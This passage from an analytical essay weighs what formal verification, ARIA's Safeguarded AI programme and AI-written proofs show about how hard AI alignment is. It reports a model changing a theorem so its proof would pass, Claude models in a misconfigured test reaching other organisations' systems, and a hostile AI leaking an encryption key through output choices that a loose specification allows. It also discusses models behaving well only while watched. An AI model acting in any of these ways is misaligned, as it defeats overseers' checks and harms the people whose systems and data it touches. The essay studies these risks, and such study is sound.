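Dickson accepted that AI would get better at writing proofs but doubted that it would help much with models and specifications before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Omohundro expected rapid progress in both. The work on Signal and the 123 libraries shows that Omohundro was right about proofs. Dickson now looks too pessimistic about software specifications, since AI models helped write Signal's. But the specifications that Claude wrote alone in the SWE-Proof tests often omitted requirements, and none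 of these projects required a model of biology or society.

Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using. It might have a hidden backdoor or a manufacturing defect, and somebody using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer running it. Omohundro and Tegmark's answer is hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, so that an altered machine can no longer identify itself as the verified one. This would help against later tampering, but somebody would still have to check that the factory built the machine correctly. Dickson is right that such guarantees would need physical inspections as well as proofs.

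Overall, Omohundro's argument is stronger for secure devices and infrastructure, which he said were his main concern, and Dickson's is stronger for harms that depend on how people and other living things respond.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since 2024, with a budget of £59 million. David Dalrymple first directed its Safeguarded AI programme, which Nora Ammann now leads. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, explains that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

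The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine UK teams joined the applications part. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the next stage of the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected and would soon have most of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that stage to the mathematical tools.

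ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to its web page, it did so because the plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and this had turned out to be false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run an equally dangerous model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

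The second thesis therefore focuses on making society more resilient through verified software, hardware and critical infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations and water systems. This is much closer to the parser claim, because a theorem about a firewall can cover attacks by any AI without a proof about the AI itself.

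Ammann still hopes to widen what researchers can model. ARIA is funding a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. It should be able to express limits on how much an AI's action increases the probability of harm. For the pandemic claim, such a limit might be

$$\Pr[\text{pandemic} \mid \text{AI answers}] - \Pr[\text{pandemic} \mid \text{AI does nothing}] \;\le\; \delta$$

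This is a better specification than "no pandemic", since pandemics also happen without AI. But someone still has to calculate the two probabilities, which brings back the problem of modelling people and viruses. Ammann's thesis suggests that in fields such as epidemiology, verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. It also lists as unsolved the problem Dickson raised of how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system actually in use.

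*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes ARIA's new cybersecurity funding. ARIA has chosen eight projects, worth £22 million in total, whose targets include software to contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. The most concrete example on ARIA's page is a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how medicine supply chains operate. The page describes no finished verified system. The cybersecurity projects should provide a tougher test before the programme ends in late 2027, because Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says a separate team will use AI tools to attack the products.

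## What the successes show about how hard alignment is

The verified kernels, compilers and libraries show that people can prove strong safety properties of some systems, and that AI can now do most of the proof work. But these successes are only weak evidence that alignment is easy. They are mainly useful because they let people do some things safely without solving alignment first.

### Cheaper proofs

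Until recently, cost alone was a good reason to doubt that proofs would matter much for AI safety. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an analysis aimed partly at funders, assumes that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4. Even if experts could now verify seL4 in eight person-years, Linux would take

$$8 \times 4{,}000^2 = 128 \text{ million person-years}$$

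The analysis's most plausible estimate was that AI would make verification 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years. The Signal project, whose proofs took 20 person-weeks, may already have achieved a speedup of more than 10 times, although any comparison with seL4 is rough.

The benefit of making proofs easier depends on how much of a project's work is proof. seL4's abstract specification took 4 person-months and its proof took 20 person-years. If proofs took 100 times less effort, the two together would take about 38 times less. For a general AI system, most of the work might go into describing the world and defining harm. If that were 90% of the work (an invented figure), the same improvement in proofs would reduce the total effort by only about 10%.

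AI can help with specifications too, but however good the AI is, "we need to know what we want," as the cyber-resilience analysis points out.

### Using the work of an untrusted AI

A machine-checked proof lets people use an AI's work without trusting the AI, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. People write down what a program must do, the AI returns a program and a proof that it does this, and people run the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

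Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and a person reading 200 lines an hour would need 65,000 hours to finish it. Mathematicians can rely on it without reading it, because a computer has checked the proof and the statement of the theorem fits on one line.

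Proof checkers may also be useful in training. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. David Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025 that a proof checker is much harder to cheat, because the program has to be correct in every case. But a model can still cheat by changing the theorem, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with CertiCoq, so developers have to lock the theorem's statement in advance.

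Even with a fixed statement, a hostile AI can exploit whatever the specification leaves open. Suppose a function must return the position of a given number in a list, and the specification accepts any position where the number appears. If the number appears in eight places, the program can send three bits of hidden information through its choice of position, since $2^3 = 8$. A program that can read a 256-bit encryption key could leak the whole key in 86 answers, all correct. The specification could prevent this by requiring the first position, which leaves only one correct answer.

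Some work, such as advising on which research to pursue, has no specification to check against. Ammann writes that ARIA's approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but that how much they can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An AI's aims also matter if it helps write the specifications.

Checked proofs would be useful whether alignment is easy or hard, and more useful if it is hard, so their success is little evidence either way.

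### Removing flaws that an AI could exploit

Verified infrastructure could limit the damage from a misaligned or misused AI. Galois, which develops formal methods, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that finding and fixing bugs one at a time is a losing strategy. It cites Mozilla's use of AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one flaw defenders missed. Fixing flaws is also slow. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed by early November 2026, it knew of patches for only 629.

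A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers have a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. According to the cyber-resilience analysis, memory-safety bugs account for 70% of security vulnerabilities. If the same share held here and a proof ruled out those 70 flaws, their chance of finding all of the other 30 would be $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. That is a big improvement, but the program would probably still have a flaw.

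*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks formal verification ninth in importance, similarly predicts that proofs will help defend against AI agents that attack the systems they run on, and will secure a large share of vulnerable components, but will not eliminate every risk.

Some of the remaining risk comes from people. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They also mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent unauthorised launches of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A theorem that nobody could launch a missile without the right code would have been true the whole time. An AI might also persuade an employee to hand over a password, and a theorem about credentials would still hold.

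Verified software also protects only the people who use it. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but it is used far less than OpenSSL, which is not formally verified.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents from 2026 in which a misconfigured test environment connected Claude models to the internet and the models gained access to other organisations' systems. Proofs could have prevented this only if they had covered the environment's actual configuration or the weaknesses in those systems.

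In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The configuration error is not evidence about alignment, because people could make the same mistake with a perfectly aligned model. The models' conduct is some evidence that alignment is hard, although it's difficult to interpret because the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. A verified barrier might have contained the models without changing how they were inclined to act.

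### How people chose what to verify

People verified kernels, parsers and train controllers because they could write specifications for them. Alignment consists largely of goals that nobody can yet specify, so the success rate of these projects is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

Suppose people want guarantees of 100 properties but can write specifications for only 20, and they prove 19 of those. Their 95% success rate covers only properties that somebody can specify, so it would be a mistake to expect the same rate for the other 80, which might include "this AI never manipulates its users".

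Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing Python programs, made a related argument in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk of personal views. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong and why, rather than try to show that a model of the world is accurate enough for a safety proof.

A specification can also be formally valid but mean the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents. It concludes that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results usually follow the formal language's rules but often fail to capture the intended meaning.

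People do learn to specify more things over time. Secrecy is a much vaguer idea than a crash, but the Signal team defined it precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule for self-driving cars, did something similar for causing an accident. But both definitions leave out a lot and cover a much narrower range of behaviour than a general AI system has. If researchers could define manipulation well enough that a capable AI could not find a loophole, the selection argument would be much weaker.

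Another response is to use only software that people can specify, and avoid building general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but says this is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety", for two reasons. Ordinary code probably won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using learned systems and have to deal with their risks. A tool can also easily become an agent if somebody asks it which action to take next, carries out the answer automatically, and repeats this in a loop.

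### Proofs about the software that runs a model

A language model consists of its learned weights and ordinary software that uses them to calculate a response. Engineers might one day prove that this software makes no mistakes:

$$\forall w, x:\quad \text{run}(w, x) = f_w(x)$$

Here $w$ is the set of weights, $x$ is the input, and $f_w(x)$ is the response that a network with those weights should give. The theorem holds for every set of weights, including those of a model trained to be honest and those of one trained to deceive, so it can't help anyone tell the two models apart.

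Such a proof would still be useful. If a developer deployed the same weights it had tested, the proof would rule out software errors that made the deployed model behave differently on the same input. seL4 is useful too, because it can confine a model whatever its aims, though it doesn't reveal what they are.

Researchers can also check an agent's actions without knowing its aims. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring is the only approach to verifying agents that has demonstrably reached production use. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete the task safely. For example, a monitor might allow an agent to cancel a customer's flight and then block it from booking the replacement.

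### False confidence

As proofs become easier to produce, people may overestimate what they show. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised one of the company's software kits from a couple of short prompts, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus report that some readers concluded that verification now took only a prompt, but finding bugs doesn't prove that the rest of the code is correct.

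Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code that people wrote by hand. Whether this is wise depends on how often the specifications are too weak, especially if people stop testing because they have a proof. With invented numbers, suppose that:

- a tested program without a proof has a 2% chance of a serious fault;
- an untested program with a proof has a 0.1% chance if the specification is good;
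- an untested program with a proof has a 10% chance if the specification is too weak.

If a fraction $q$ of specifications is too weak, replacing tests with proofs reduces the risk only when

$$0.1(1-q) + 10q < 2$$

So $q$ must be below about 19%. Auditors rejected 44% of the specifications that Claude wrote alone in the SWE-Proof experiment. But the developers of Line 14 skipped unit tests and reported no later bugs, so skipping them can work when experts prepare the specification carefully. Keeping the tests as well would avoid most of this danger.

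Someone who overestimates what the proofs cover will also overestimate what those proofs imply about alignment. This false confidence is a reason to be careful with proofs, but it is not evidence that alignment is hard.

### How far the odds should move

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose, as a simplification, that alignment is either easy or hard. Let $p$ be the probability that it is easy before seeing the evidence, $a$ the probability of the evidence if it is easy, and $b$ the probability of the evidence if it is hard. The new probability that alignment is easy is

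$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The successes in formal verification depended mainly on engineers who could write specifications and on AI that became good at proofs. Both could happen whether alignment is easy or hard. As an illustration, say the successes were 95% likely if alignment is easy and 90% likely if it is hard. Somebody who started with even odds should then move only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 51\%$$

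The small difference between 95% and 90% allows for some connection between the projects' success and how hard alignment is. If AI systems were very hard to align, for example, more of them might have sabotaged the proofs or cheated so often that the projects failed.

The recent successes are far from independent evidence about how hard alignment is, because they largely result from the same improvement in language models' ability to write proofs. Ten independent successes with these likelihoods would move even odds to about 63%, but after accounting for that improvement, another verified library adds almost no evidence.

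A more optimistic reader could argue that AI that is good at proofs will also speed up alignment research, so the successes were less likely in a world where alignment is hard. The table shows the effect of that assumption and includes a result that would be much more informative. All the likelihoods are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood if alignment is easy | Likelihood if it is hard | New probability of "easy", from 50% | From 20% |
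|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in formal verification | 95% | 90% | 51% | 21% |
| The same successes, for the more optimistic reader | 95% | 70% | 58% | 25% |
| An alignment method keeps working on far more capable models | 50% | 10% | 83% | 56% |
| The same result, but the models may recognise the tests | 50% | 40% | 56% | 24% |

The successes in the first row are weak evidence, partly because they were likely in either case. Evidence can change a belief a lot only if it is much more likely in one case than in the other.

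Ammann raises the question of how well alignment methods will continue to work after large advances in AI capability or a change in how developers build AI, and answering it could produce such evidence. ARIA is also watching whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

To test an alignment method, researchers could publish predictions of how models trained with it will behave, then apply the method, without new fixes, to several generations of much more capable models. They would give each model tasks unlike those in its training, with real opportunities to gain by deceiving its users or exceeding its instructions. The method would pass if the models behaved as predicted throughout.

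This could easily fail even if alignment is easy, because the method might be poor, so the table gives it a likelihood of only 50% in that case. If alignment is hard, the method would probably break down at some point, so a success would be surprising.

The last row of the table shows that success is weaker evidence if the models can recognise the tests. A misaligned model that knows researchers are watching may behave well until they stop. If this raised the likelihood of success in the hard case from 10% to 40%, the same result would raise the probability of the easy case from 50% to only 56%, instead of 83%. Researchers would therefore need good evidence that the models could not tell the tests from real use.
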